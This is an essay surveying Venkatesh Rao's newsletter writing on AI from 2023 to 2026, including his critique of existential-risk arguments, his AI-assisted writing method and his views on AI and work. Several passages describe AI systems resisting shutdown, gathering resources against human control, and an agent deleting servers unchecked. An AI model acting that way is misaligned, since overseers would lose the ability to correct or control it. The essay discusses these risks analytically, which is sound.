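# Venkatesh Rao's writing on AI in the Contraptions newsletter, 2023 to 2026

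## Who Rao is and what he thinks AI is

Venkatesh Rao is an independent writer and management consultant with a doctorate in engineering. He has written online since 2007, for many years on a blog called Ribbonfarm. Therrien (2021), in *Interview with Venkatesh Rao*, describes him as a sought-after coach to technology executives and remarks on the many words he has coined. Nearly every claim Rao makes about AI comes with a new term.

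Rao started the newsletter in 2015. He says it was called Breaking Smart until 2019, then Ribbonfarm Studio until October 2024, when it became Contraptions. His *Sitemap* for 2021 lists a post titled "Welcome to Ribbonfarm Studio", so he may have adopted that name later than 2019. He has retired the blog, and since 5 September 2026 he has used AI at every stage of writing the newsletter.

Rao also counts as a postrationalist. The rationalists are an online community centred on the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better with tools such as probability theory, and they were early to worry about the dangers of AI. Postrationalists were close to that community but reject its faith in formal reasoning. The rationalists did much to develop the argument that Rao has opposed most persistently.

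The case for existential risk from AI runs roughly as follows. Companies are building systems that plan and act, and these may eventually outperform people at nearly everything, including designing better AI. Developers train these systems without writing their goals in by hand, and nobody can yet reliably check what a trained system will pursue. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. If it were far more capable than we are, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out. The field of alignment tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic,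 put the odds of extinction this decade above ten percent, and passes on the complaint that the figure had no basis.

### The 2022 case against special fears

Rao thinks this reasoning starts from a confusion about words. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), he first sets aside the fears he shares, such as drones that kill more efficiently than guns, software that misreads X-rays, or a bad update that disables a fleet of cars. He thinks these are engineering risks that engineers can manage in the usual ways, and he puts risks as large as nuclear weapons in the same class. He argues against the further belief that AI is dangerous in a way no earlier technology was. The argument has five steps.

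1. People describe minds with words such as "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality" and "general intelligence". Rao calls these pseudo-traits. He allows that they gesture at something real, but so loosely that a sentence containing them can read perfectly well and mean nothing. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle supplied his term for this, philosophical nonsense.
2. What the pseudo-traits jointly try to point to is the fact that there is "something it is like" to be a certain creature. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao assumes that every animal from the salamander up has this quality.
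3. A machine might have it too. Rao doubts that computation is enough, but he grants the point for the sake of argument and imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with equivalent silicon circuits. He finds no good reason why experience must disappear along the way, and none why it must survive.
4. To speak of superintelligence is to add a second condition, that the machine's experience engages with reality more richly than ours does. Hyperanthropomorphism is the habit of projecting human traits onto AI and then inflating them, without establishing either condition.
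5. The AI of 2022 fails the first condition, and the usual evidence does nothing to support the second.

Rao argues that the number of moves a program can look ahead in a closed game doesn't measure intelligence, a general trait that nobody has managed to define. The usual evidence for superintelligence is an extrapolation from such numbers. Because a person can think two moves ahead and a Go program thirty, people infer that there is a scale called intelligence on which the program's successors will stand far above us. Rao's counterexample is a printed bus timetable, which "thinks" a thousand moves ahead and holds more than most passengers could memorise. He applies the same objection to the "superintentions" of a future machine, and so to the project of aligning them with ours.

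Rao does name conditions under which the fear would make sense. In passages that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he says a machine would have to be situated, with a place in the world and a boundary around it, and embodied, made of matter that it cares about protecting or growing. Such a machine could have what he calls worldlike experience. An infant gets this by sorting a confusing stream of sensation into self and everything else, which works because the world is divided that way. A model trained on text and images scraped from the internet gets something like a dream at best, with no distance, bodies or physics in it. If someone built a robot modeled on the infant and greatly increased all its abilities, there might be an alignment problem that deserved special attention. Rao thought getting there was about as likely as discovering that ghosts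 are real. He was writing about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

### What his critics replied

The standard reply is that all this misses the argument for existential risk, which assumes nothing about inner experience. A chess program wins without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. The worry is about a system that can find the actions that lead to a given outcome in the wider world, as the chess program does on the board. One reader in the LessWrong discussion stopped reading the essay early for this reason. Another asked why a machine could beat everybody at chess but not at politics or war. A third objected that if a road closes on Monday, the timetable is wrong and cannot correct itself. This objection is fair, because much of what people mean when they call a planner intelligent is that it can change the plan.

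People who warn about the dangers of superintelligence also object to projecting human traits onto AI, which Rao accuses them of doing. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects anthropomorphic arguments even when they would help its own case, such as the idea that future AIs will resent having worked without pay.

Someone who shared *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the essay would get no serious answer there or on LessWrong. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes did give it one on LessWrong, though he admitted to having skimmed the essay. He responded to its ending, writing that if a powerful agent needs a body, then people can train AI in bodies, and eventually they will. He asked whether Rao believed that nobody will ever build such a machine, that it will not want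 to crush humanity, or that it will not be able to. Byrnes rejects all three claims.

Rao comes closest to the third in a comment on the newsletter's site that appears to be his response. He writes that an AI with full worldlike experience would present a normal engineering risk, closer to "aligning" with sharks or the Covid virus, and that more computing power would not change this because the difficulty lies in coping with the world, not in calculating. The virus is an odd example to reassure readers with, because it killed millions of people without having a mind, which is close to his critics' point.

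The disagreement rests on Rao's premise, stated without much support, that competence in the open world depends on having experienced a world. This implies that a text-trained system should stay clumsy outside closed games, whatever its size. If the premise is wrong, most of the essay doesn't address the subject that frightens people.

### Persons made of text

A few months later, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine acquired a chat persona known as Sydney, whose messages to users were by turns charming, sulky and furious. Sydney prompted Rao to look at machines from the outside in *Text is All You Need*, published on 18 February. He worked from transcripts because he had not yet tried Sydney himself.

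His subject is personhood, which he defines narrowly. An entity is a person if it gets another person to treat it unironically as human and to feel treated as human in return. He acknowledges that the definition is circular, but says it needs only one agreed person as a starting point. The attachment must also be involuntary. Tom Hanks's character in *Cast Away* talks to a volleyball, but it does not qualify as a person because he could stop pretending. Some of Sydney's users apparently could not stop treating it as a person. Rao concludes that personhood in this sense requires only a large amount of text and some statistics, not a body or consciousness.

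Rao's best example is the actor David Suchet as Hercule Poirot. Agatha Christie condensed people she had known into a text, Suchet absorbed the text, and viewers responded to somebody who never existed. Rao thinks a language model does both Christie's job and Suchet's. The example is less clean than he makes it, because Suchet did not work from text alone. He also got Poirot's mincing walk by clenching a penny between his buttocks. Rao answers that bodies add little beyond colour. As a blogger, he has met many people first through text, and they mostly turned out as expected in person.

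Rao argues that text cannot supply doubt. To doubt is to notice that one's words may not match the world, and a system that has only words has nothing to check them against. He thought this explained why Sydney kept sliding into confident paranoia. A commenter under the essay objected that it should be fairly easy to build a model that convinces people it is full of doubt. Rao's own standard for personhood requires only a convincing performance, so he needs a reason to hold doubt to a stricter test. His reason is that doubt belongs to being, which he distinguishes from personhood, and here he returns to his 2022 argument about embodiment.

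The essay also contains an early version of a claim Rao keeps returning to, that mediocrity is central to how AI works. Computers had long beaten people wherever somebody keeps score, and few minded, since few people stake their identity on being the best in the world at Go. The new systems express banal opinions, write pedestrian essays and agonise over relationships, as do the billions of people who wrote their training data. Flux's *Why mediocrity seems to be the key*, a later interview with Rao, puts the claim in its title, and the host introduces AI there as neither a god nor a scam. Rao's "mediocre" is compatible with great ability, and even in early 2023 he granted that the bots commanded more information than he did. He means that they had become ordinary at things for which nobody can say what "better" would be. Rao himself distinguishes models trained to imitate people, which this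 account fits, from models trained to raise a score, about which it tells us much less.

### Ooze and telescopes

By the autumn Rao was less interested in the persons that AI can perform than in what lies underneath them. In *Fear of Oozification*, dated 29 September 2023, he defines oozification as repeatedly replacing systems built from large parts under many rules with systems built from smaller parts under fewer rules. Each replacement gives a technology more ways to develop and makes it less certain which it will take. He also says the parts become fewer, but he must mean fewer kinds of parts, since one of his examples is the electric car, which replaces a single engine with hundreds of battery cells and several motors.

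AI is his clearest case. The chips that run a model are large grids of very simple computing elements, and they mostly multiply matrices (tables of numbers). There is hardly any designed structure above that. Rao thinks the means of control are just as formless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the ratings nudge its behaviour. He compares this to smothering a fire with foam. Engineers at the time joked that AI was a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley mask. Rao thinks AI is more like the whole swamp than any creature in it.

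Soon afterwards, in *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, he tied the idea to price: when intelligence costs almost nothing, people can use it freely on the smallest details. Oozification describes well how people build AI, but Rao presents it as a law of all technology, which stretches it too far. He even counts the shipping container, a far larger unit than the sacks it replaced, because it made cargo uniform. If both smaller and larger units confirm the thesis, it is hard to say what would count against it. Rao sketches several endings for the process, and the one he promises to resist is a fearful shutdown of technological development through regulation.

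In *A Camera, Not an Engine* (December 2023), Rao proposes that people discovered AI rather than invented it. He compares it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which collects infrared light from galaxies that already exist. Software then adds false colours to make the result visible to us. He argues that a language model similarly picks up structure that already exists in a body of text too large for anyone to hold in mind. The title reverses that of Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a book on how economic theories produce the behaviour they seem merely to describe.

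If that is right, intelligence is a property of data, and training only brings it out. Rao reads "7-billion-parameter model" like "six-foot tape measure", with the number indicating how much data the model can measure. Different data should then yield different intelligences, and he imagines a model trained on records of solar flares that could predict where the sun will flare next. On this view, no one can take AI back either, because a discovery can't be undone.

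He also suggested that models were "perhaps" already about as clever as their training data could make them. This is the weakest part of his argument. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Rao had mentioned in 2022, learned without any human games, generating its own data by playing against itself. One could defend the camera comparison by saying that the program was looking at the rules of Go, but then "data" would include anything a program could work out for itself, and it would no longer limit how clever the program could become.

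### An agent that runs all night

A company might tell an AI agent to halve its cloud-computing bill and leave it running overnight. The agent reads logs, writes scripts, shuts down servers, checks the bill and continues. Comparing AI to a camera doesn't account for this ability to act.

In *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, Rao (2026) discusses agents directly and admits that they look like engines. He starts from a definition he got from Sreeram Kannan, the founder of Eigenlabs, in which intelligence is a unit of information driving a unit of energy. An agent is then a feedback loop that sees, thinks, acts and registers the gap between what it expected and what happened. It is in camera mode when it sees more than it does, producing more information than it uses. When the reverse is true, it is in engine mode, and the surplus becomes unintended consequences, often for other people. Rao rejects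 the answer that an agent is simply both. On his account, the overnight agent is a camera if it finds out what each server does before touching it, and an engine if it starts deleting and checks only the bill.

The sequel has an answer, but it changes Rao's thesis. In 2023 he used "camera" to say what AI is, but by mid-2026 he uses it to describe one way of running AI, and he ends by asking which way we will choose. He offers no common unit for seeing and doing, so borderline cases are a matter of judgment. He says existing agents look like engines because people have used them in "playable" domains such as chess, where all the information is on the board and failures come from bad calculation. He adds that few real domains are as playable as chess. Yet in the subtitle of *The Curiously Playable Universe*, from 5 September 2026, he says that more of the universe looks playable than we expected,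 which would mean that engines would work well in more domains.

The sequel does not address the harder problem of an agent with the wrong goal. Camera mode is Rao's good case, in which a patient agent studies its surroundings and then makes small, well-aimed moves. An agent that behaved this way in pursuit of the wrong goal would also fit the existential-risk argument, since feedback helps an agent reach its goal but does not improve the goal. Rao also now describes systems that sense, act and harm bystanders without asking whether they have inner experience, and his critics in 2022 were asking him to grant little more than that.

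### Humans as mitochondria

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (12 September 2026), Rao stops treating AI as a separate thing. He proposes that human culture is going through something comparable to the origin of the eukaryotic cell, from which all plants and animals descend, with people in the role of the mitochondria and AI as the nucleus. About two billion years ago, one simple cell entered a permanent partnership with another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. During the same long transition, the cell's genes came to sit inside a nucleus, though biologists still dispute the order of events.

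His evidence is that language models grew out of books, forums, code, jokes and arguments people had left on networked computers, and that they still depend on people for their objectives and surroundings. HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*, are artificial brains in boxes, an idea Rao traces to the mid-20th century, before there was an internet to learn from. He accuses most of today's debate of "premature ontogenic closure", meaning that people argue over whether AI will be good or bad, or will destroy humanity, before anyone has properly asked what it is. He compares words like "super" and "general" to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the heavens.

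Rao calls the metaphor pre-moral and claims only that it points to possible futures, but it is hard to keep it that neutral. Most of the mitochondrion's genes have moved to the nucleus, and no mitochondrion can now live outside a cell. A reader who takes the comparison seriously therefore has a reason to worry about human control that doesn't depend on superintelligence. The metaphor usefully draws attention to the company and the people around the overnight agent, but somebody still has to predict what the agent will do.

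In November Rao turned the advice into a general rule. Bownds (2026), in *The Profligacy Principle*, summarises it as a reversal of Occam's razor, in which people faced with something really new should produce many competing descriptions before deciding which ones are necessary. By that rule the existential-risk account should still be among the candidates, and Rao himself seems to have closed the question too early with the ghosts of 2022. He could say that nonsense does not qualify as a description, but he would then have to show that goal-seeking without inner experience is nonsense, which his own account of agents makes difficult.

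## Writing with AI, from labelled experiments to the default

Rao had been writing with AI for about a year and a half when he compared people and AI to parts of a single cell. He divides this work into two periods on the newsletter's About page. From early 2025, he declared his use of AI essay by essay, usually shared his prompts and methods, and kept the results in an opt-in section called Sloptraptions. The name joins "contraptions" to "slop", the common insult for careless AI output. Since 5 September 2026, the whole newsletter has been "fully AI-native", and he no longer labels his use of AI.

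Rao's labelling was not entirely consistent. When a reader of *Introducing Slotraptions, AI-assisted textual contraptions* asked for a prompt or two, Rao replied that sharing them was too much work and that he would publish only short summaries of the recipes. In spring 2025, he had ChatGPT expand one passage of *A Random Walk Down Meme Street* and marked its start and end. He guessed that the passage made up less than a tenth of the essay, and said he would probably stop flagging such small amounts, so an unlabelled essay from later in 2025 may contain some generated text. By May 2026, the label on *Capital Must Seek Delight* no longer promised a recipe.

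The mix of handwritten and AI-assisted writing also varied. It was roughly half and half according to Newsletterly's *Contraptions*, an aggregator's copy of an earlier About page. But Rao's own list of Sloptraptions has no entries between 10 January and 15 May 2026. The last entry, "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses", came out on 31 August.

### The method of 2025

In *Terms of Centaur Service*, from April 2025, Rao called himself a centaur, meaning a human and an AI working together as one author. He would take an idea, sometimes a single line, and have ChatGPT turn it into an essay, usually over several rounds of prompting. He would then write an essay by hand to connect several of these pieces. *Terms of Centaur Service* is one such essay, connecting three AI-assisted pieces from the week before, on memory, on language models as index funds and on the tariff wars. He did the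 connecting himself partly because he enjoyed it and partly because the models of the time were bad at it.

Rao spent an hour or two on an essay written with AI, compared with seven to ten hours on one of similar length written alone, though he said the high-level thinking took about the same effort. He was publishing three times as often as before. He also found that tone affected the answers, so he cast the model as a junior employee, a research assistant or a Supreme Court clerk, depending on the job.

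Rao suggested that readers who could not keep up get their own AI to summarise him. Bownds (2026), in *Venkatesh Rao's 'World Machines'*, did this with an essay that seemed "a bit opaque and wordy". Rao argues that the extra words connect the writer's context with the reader's, so it is less absurd than it sounds for one model to expand a line into a thousand words and another to shrink it again. He is half right, because a model can add facts and connections that the reader lacks, but it can't convey more of Rao's thinking than he put into his prompts and his choices among the drafts.

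### One essay, step by step

The best-documented Sloptraptions essay is Rao's *To Know Is to Stage*, from the same spring. A computer's processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and moving data can use more energy than calculating with it. The essay argues that intelligence therefore lies in deciding what to fetch from memory, and when, given the time and energy fetching takes. Recently used memories, which the essay calls warm, take the least to fetch. Rao linked the raw transcript and published a summary of the six-stage procedure.

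1. Rao gave ChatGPT the thesis, two fields to draw on (computing and cultural memory) and several sources, including the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block.
2. He directed it to write separate short arguments, for instance that memory in use is expensive and that most of the memory anyone uses is shared.
3. He set the shape, three sections of three points each. The last point would be that intelligent beings live "out of order", rehearsing the future and revisiting the past, much as a processor runs whichever instructions have their data ready. ChatGPT made this into an outline with a word budget.
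4. ChatGPT wrote the full draft, section by section, while Rao adjusted the tone and asked for recurring images of warmth.
5. Rao chose the title and described an illustration, which ChatGPT generated.
6. He asked ChatGPT to write up what they had done.

The published account of who did what is therefore ChatGPT's. In *The Ecstasy of Deep Influence*, from April 2025, Rao says that ChatGPT often describes such sessions as a meeting of equals when he thinks he was in charge, and that he leaves the description uncorrected. Even so, it is fairly clear that Rao supplied the thesis, structure and judgment, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences.

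A commenter on the essay, evidently Rao, says that one of his arguments dropped out of it, namely that a brain is intelligent only when connected to a larger, external store of memory. The bibliography still cites Block as support for an "early claim" about subjective experience, and Searle as motivation for the main idea. The essay makes no such early claim, and it mentions neither philosopher outside the bibliography.

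This did no great harm, but a person writing the sentences would probably have noticed it. Grunewald (2026) makes a similar case in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, arguing that writing is part of thinking and that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the passage ChatGPT added to *A Random Walk Down Meme Street* dates the Dutch Republic's height to about 1588–1672, but says the republic at its height "seemed unstoppable" until a war that began in 1780, more than a century later.

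*In Defense of AI Writing* (Entis, 2026) counters this line of reasoning by arguing that having something to say and writing well are different gifts, so a person with only the first may benefit from help with the second. That defence hardly applies to Rao, who could already do both.

### The first essay without a label

The new policy began with *The Curiously Playable Universe*. Its opening example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rao attributes the result to a change in mathematics rather than in machines. In his account, mathematicians had spent a century turning their subject into something like a game, with defined positions, legal moves and a reliable way to tell who has won.

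He calls a domain playable to the degree that it meets five conditions. People can compress enough of it into a "state", like the position on a board; the available actions are fairly stable; situations recur; outcomes show which play was better; and the environment changes slowly enough for past lessons to keep working. Farmers made nature more playable by fixing plants in fields and seasons, and money made trade more playable by making unlike goods comparable. He bases his hypothesis that more of the universe is playable than we expected on such cases. AI makes it easier to turn a domain into a game, because a neural network can learn the domain's regularities without anybody writing them down. Once machines have automated a game, people move on to a bigger one that includes the old game as a piece.

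Rao raises an objection from the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how states simplify forests and populations to make them easier to manage, and lose sight of whatever the simplification leaves out. Rao answers that nearly every useful model leaves things out, and that it should be judged by whether it keeps what the game requires. He grants that this is hardest in politics, where "the pieces know they are pieces" and change their behaviour when measured.

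In a coda, Rao explains that he had the hypothesis before he started the essay but kept it from ChatGPT. He asked about Lean, the history of mathematics, programming and physics to see whether the idea would emerge without his suggesting it. He stated it only afterwards, and then used the model to work on the outline and the prose. Withholding the hypothesis was a sensible precaution, since ChatGPT tends to go along with whatever its user proposes. But this was a weak test, because Rao admits that the hypothesis guided which trails he followed. Starting with child-rearing or diplomacy, which he lists among the domains likely to resist the hypothesis, would have been a harder test.

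The first unlabelled essay contains a notice about AI use and several paragraphs on method, which is more than some of the labelled essays had. The About page adds Rao's style rules. He doesn't try to make the model sound like his earlier self, since he sees nothing in that voice worth preserving. He leaves its verbal habits alone, including favourite words such as "load-bearing", because he wouldn't micromanage a human collaborator either. His main exception is to force longer paragraphs, because he finds the model's strings of one-line paragraphs hard to read closely. *The Curiously Playable Universe* follows this rule only in the coda. Most of the rest is in very short paragraphs, many only one sentence long.

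### Does he owe readers a label?

On the About page, Rao argues that writers have the same responsibility for a text however it was produced, so they never have a duty to disclose AI use. He also gives three practical reasons for no longer labelling AI-assisted text as a courtesy: enough readers have learned to read it, those who haven't can use a detector, and companies that train models can now cope with generated text in their data. He had rejected the duty in April 2025, well before he thought these practical conditions were in place. If none of them held, he would have a reason to bring back labels as a courtesy, but still no duty to do so.

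He says he stands behind his writing as he always has, "shiftily, inconsistently, and unreliably". He is joking, but he is also conceding a good deal. He says that AI lets him go into "details I can't properly comprehend", and an author can probably answer for such details only by taking the blame afterwards. Taking the blame doesn't answer Grunewald's complaint that unlabelled AI writing is rude and misleading, because readers can be misled about how a text was made even when its author takes responsibility for every error.

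Rao compares AI to Google, a library or a spell-checker, all of which writers use without declaring it. But a spell-checker does not supply the argument, and in *Terms of Centaur Service* Rao says ChatGPT contributed things he did not know even after 13 years of consulting in the semiconductor industry. Writers can learn new things from a library too, but they are normally expected to say so if they copy a page from a book. Rao also rejects this expectation. Following the novelist Jonathan Lethem, he holds that all writing is made from other people's words and that the originality we credit to single authors is mostly a convention. A reader can accept that and still want to know whether the named author chose the words.

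The blanket notice on the About page protects Rao from the charge of deceiving anyone who reads it, but it doesn't accompany an essay when someone shares it. When Bownds (2025) passed on a Sloptraptions essay in *Bigger AI models are failing faster*, Bownds repeated its label. Someone who is sent a link to an essay from October 2026 sees no label to repeat.

Rao gives no evidence that readers have learned to read this kind of text, and the comments on one of his own essays, from July 2026, suggest that they haven't. His regular readers had well over a year of practice by then. One had been puzzled to disagree with him so much, and felt it made sense after learning that AI wrote the piece. Another asked whether an AI had written it, and Rao had to point out that a note in the essay said so. A third always assumed that essays on the harms of AI came from humans, and was almost always wrong.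 These few comments can't show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that people can sense something is off without knowing what, even when the text is labelled.

The claim about detectors holds up better for Rao's own essays, which should be easy to catch because he leaves the model's habits in place. He recommends Pangram, a detector that he says works within Substack, the platform that hosts the newsletter. But he reports no error rates, readers must already be suspicious to run a check, and a score for the wording doesn't show who had the ideas. Pangram's founder, Max Spero, does not share Rao's calm. *The Thinking is All That's Left* (Mallazzo, 2026) cites an interview in which Spero says "we can't let AI writing take over the internet".

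Rao's main practical worry was training. Models that learn from the output of earlier models can lose variety and accuracy, which is known as model collapse, and he did not want his untagged essays to contribute to it. He now thinks that training methods increasingly detect generated text and allow for it. Again he cites no source, and outsiders can't easily check what companies do with their data. This claim also depends on detection, so it is not independent of the previous one, and text that blends a person's wording with a model's is presumably harder to sort than either alone. Whether training methods can handle generated text should matter a great deal if, as Rao held in 2023, a model's intelligence comes from its data.

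In April 2025 Rao suspected that people would have given *LLMs as Index Funds*, his first modest AI-assisted hit, more credit if he had hidden the AI's part in it. Some readers took the separate section as an admission of lower quality. He now regards labelling as a signal that AI use is shameful, and describes himself as anti-humanist, though not anti-human. Still, if a label changes how much credit readers give him, it gives them information they care about. He thinks they are wrong to care, which is a reason to argue with them but doesn't obviously justify leaving the label off.

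### What changed for him and his readers

Rao describes the effect on his work as "pure upside", though the losses matter more to some readers than to him. AI tones down his personal habits, such as two-by-two diagrams, caricatured types and coined terms. It also dilutes his generation's irony, which he blames on the sincerity of millennials in the training data. But it makes his work more ambitious, because he can enter fields where he has no business being and build larger speculative structures than he could hold together alone. He has always defended such structures as often entertaining food for thought. By that standard the change may well be a good one, though it is worse for anybody who reads him to learn whether the speculation is true.

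Readers have disagreed about Rao's use of AI. In April 2025 he reported that subscriptions were volatile but up on balance, and that one acquaintance had left because he could not in good conscience support AI use, even in a separate section. Forte Labs' *A new, powerful definition of intelligence is emerging* noted that a language model had co-authored *To Know Is to Stage*, praised the piece and built on its central idea. In comments on the July 2026 essay, one reader found the prose "way too confident" and another asked Rao to write for humans. Rao answered a similar request by saying that he saw no value in a human-voiced version and that the newsletter was "unabashedly slop-positive".

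Rao's posts typically got more likes after he dropped the labels, though likes are only a rough measure of how readers responded. The twelve posts on his Sloptraptions list from December 2025 to August 2026 had a median of 26 likes. The twelve posts in his archive from 5 September to 16 November 2026 had a median of about 60, and one of them, "Cognitive Mercantilism", reached 935. But Sloptraptions was an opt-in section, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from dropping the labels and how much from a larger audience or more popular subjects.

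### Quoting him

Rao stands behind the wording of essays published since 5 September 2026, but he may not have composed it. It is safe to say that he argued or published something, but riskier to treat a phrase as evidence of his temperament or of how carefully he chose his words. For example, the term "cognitive mercantilism", his label for hoarding intelligence as if there were a fixed stock of it, could have come from him or from ChatGPT. Rao himself may not always know, since in April 2025 he already found it increasingly hard to tell which of the original bits were his.

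The same caution applies to the Sloptraptions essays of 2025 and 2026, although those are at least labelled. It applies much less to an essay's thesis, because if Rao worked as he did on *To Know Is to Stage* and *The Curiously Playable Universe*, he had the main idea before the model wrote anything. But the supporting examples, including any dates and historical claims, need checking before anyone repeats them on his authority.

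## What AI does to culture, work and institutions

In *Cognitive Mercantilism*, Rao (2026) compares the current panic about AI to how Europeans thought about wealth before capitalism. His source is Joyce Appleby's 2010 history of capitalism, *The Relentless Revolution*. As he retells it, mercantilists believed that a country grew rich by holding land and bullion and by selling more abroad than it bought. Capitalism began when people found that they could create wealth as well as capture it, and that ordinary people could be customers as well as labourers. Rao takes four mercantilist beliefs from Appleby and replaces "wealth" with "intelligence".

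| What mercantilists believed about wealth | What Rao thinks people now believe about intelligence |
|---|---|
| Land, crops and precious metals are finite, so one country's gain is another's loss. | Intelligence is a fixed resource in human brains and their products, so countries and companies should compete for talent and hoard patents, copyrights and AI models. |
| The poor are ignorant and unruly, and elites must govern them for their own good. | Less intelligent people will misuse powerful tools or fall for nonsense, so cognitive elites must regulate what they do. |
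| Supply is what matters, and only elites have a surplus to spend. | What matters is controlling the supply of intelligence and keeping its price high. Hardly anyone asks how much of it ordinary people might want. |
| Most people are fit only for farm work, and without it they would be useless mouths to feed. | Most people are fit only for low-grade mental work, and automating it would leave billions of useless minds. |

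Rao is most interested in the last pair. Perhaps 80 percent of people once worked the land, and in rich countries a tiny minority now feeds everyone else. The rest did not become useless. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, yet he eats far more varied food than an early modern peasant did, and it hardly matters that he can't grow any of it. He concludes that AI could do the same for intelligence, so that most people consume a lot of it but produce little.

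For that to happen, people would have to want more intelligence than they have now. Rao finds a precedent in what historians call the industrious revolution. Before steam-powered factories, ordinary Britons acquired a taste for tobacco, tea, sugar and colourful Indian cottons, and the working year grew from about 250 days to 300. He says much of the increase was voluntary, because people wanted money to buy these things. Economic historians still argue over how much was voluntary, since high food prices also make people work longer.

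Rao's criticism of the first belief is fair, because a company that wants more of a model's intelligence can run another copy, which nobody can do with bullion. Rao was closer to the mercantilists in 2023, when he held that intelligence already lay in human text and that training only brought it out. He is less fair in attributing the second belief to the people he has in mind. Those who worry that a model will help build a virus are usually thinking of a few malicious people, not of the stupidity of the masses. None of the four beliefs concerns a system that escapes human control, so the comparison does not affect the argument for existential risk.

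### What would people sell?

Rao can buy food because he sells writing and advice, which is cognitive work. Farm workers who left the land also had other work to sell. They and their children went into mills, shops and offices, where employers needed them because the machines of the time could do only part of the work. If AI takes over the old mental work and then most of the new work that appears, a person who loses a job may not find another that pays enough to cover the rent.

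Britons paid for their tea by working about fifty extra days a year, which they could do only because somebody wanted to hire them. Neither this example nor the farming one explains how people would pay for what they consume once employers no longer need the extra days. Intelligence might become cheap enough for everyone to afford, though food and housing would still cost money. Customers might prefer a human nurse or teacher, people might own shares in the companies that run AI, or governments might tax those companies and pass the money on. Each of these possibilities needs an argument beyond the history of farming.

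Techdirt's *The Policy Risk Of Closing Off New Paths To Value Too Early* (2026) offers Rao some support. It points out that technology has rarely spared skilled or well-paid workers, so AI's reach into the professions is less new than it looks. It also argues that societies can absorb a new technology by accepting new ways of using the surplus, without turning every productivity gain directly into ordinary jobs. On this view, people might make a living from activities that few of us now count as work, though somebody would still have to pay for them.

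A reader commenting on Transformer, a site that covers AI policy, disagrees. The commenter argues that history is a poor guide because earlier machines saved labour, while AI threatens the scarcity of human cognitive labour itself. A panic can also be right even if it resembles an older, mistaken one. In the commenter's view, Plato was wrong to fear writing, but the critics of algorithmic social media were mostly correct.

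The historian Adam Tooze had made a broader objection three weeks before Rao's essay came out. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) describes how people start from uncertainty, turn to history and settle on a story with a reassuring end. Those who invoke the nuclear arms race, for example, know that the world survived it. Tooze does not mention Rao, and he criticizes the comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project. He thinks the comparison fails because of the money involved, since winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market.

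Rao's essay fits Tooze's pattern well, except that Rao states the reassuring conclusion openly. His comforting analogy may still be accurate, but readers have reason to look for what is new this time, which is that AI might do the replacement jobs too. Rao was less reassuring in *Every Story is a Degrowth Story!*, where he listed AI, climate change and reactionary movements born on the internet as three large "unmanaged forces of destruction and creation" (Rao, 2025).

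A further objection is compatible with Rao's view that intelligence is becoming abundant. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue that new frontier models become commodities within months, and that lasting wealth will go to whoever holds the scarce positions that intelligence must pass through to be useful. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. If they are right, Rao is right that hoarding intelligence is futile, but people can still hoard those scarce positions.

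Rao's conclusion implies that people who do little mental work for a living will use much more AI and gain a good deal from it. We can check this, though he gives no date or number. Rising use alone would be weak evidence, because use could spread while the typical household's income falls. People would then have become consumers of intelligence, as he expects, but without the prosperity that makes the farming story a happy one.

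### Smaller teams and looser organisations

The Nobel-winning economist Joel Mokyr worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*. Rao had already written about how to design institutions in *Beyond Szabo Scaling*, on 11 September 2025. Nick Szabo, an early theorist of digital money, wanted large groups to cooperate while trusting one another as little as possible. Bitcoin works roughly like this, and its designer deliberately limited what it can compute. Rao finds Szabo's ideal gloomy and would rather maximise "societal expressivity", loosely the range of things that people and machines can do together at a given scale. He would also build more expressivity than anyone yet needs, because people tend to discover uses for it later.

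Rao borrows two terms from computing. Miniaturisation means shrinking the smallest team that can do something no single person could, which he puts at 2 to 50 full-time people. Orchestration means combining such teams while losing as little of their creativity as possible. He thinks companies are bad at this because they organise themselves around what their managers can keep track of. He guesses that a division of 10,000 people is at best a hundred creative units of 100 people each, stacked like bricks.

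In Rao's account, AI dramatically shrinks the unit of people who work together. His earlier units include a hundred draughtsmen in a 1950s firm and a start-up of two or three people in 2007. When he asks ChatGPT about aeroplanes, the unit is the part of his brain that knows about aeroplanes, working with a condensed version of what everyone else has written about them. Fifteen minutes of this can produce a decent essay.

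Rao looks to protocols for orchestration. These are shared procedures that let people coordinate without a common boss or a market price. For example, the community around the cryptocurrency Ethereum coordinates through video calls, messaging and version-control software, with bursts of intense work at events. Rao has a stake in this idea because he was running a research programme on protocols with funding from the crypto world.

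Rao suggests in the essay that people in an economy full of AI might sell thin slices of what they know. How pleasant that would be depends on who sets the price, because piecework and gig work also consist of short, separately paid jobs. The slice also has to add something to what AI can already do. Rao rated the ChatGPT of August 2025 as a "competent grad student with weird blindspots", and as the blind spots shrink, employers have less reason to pay a person to cover them.

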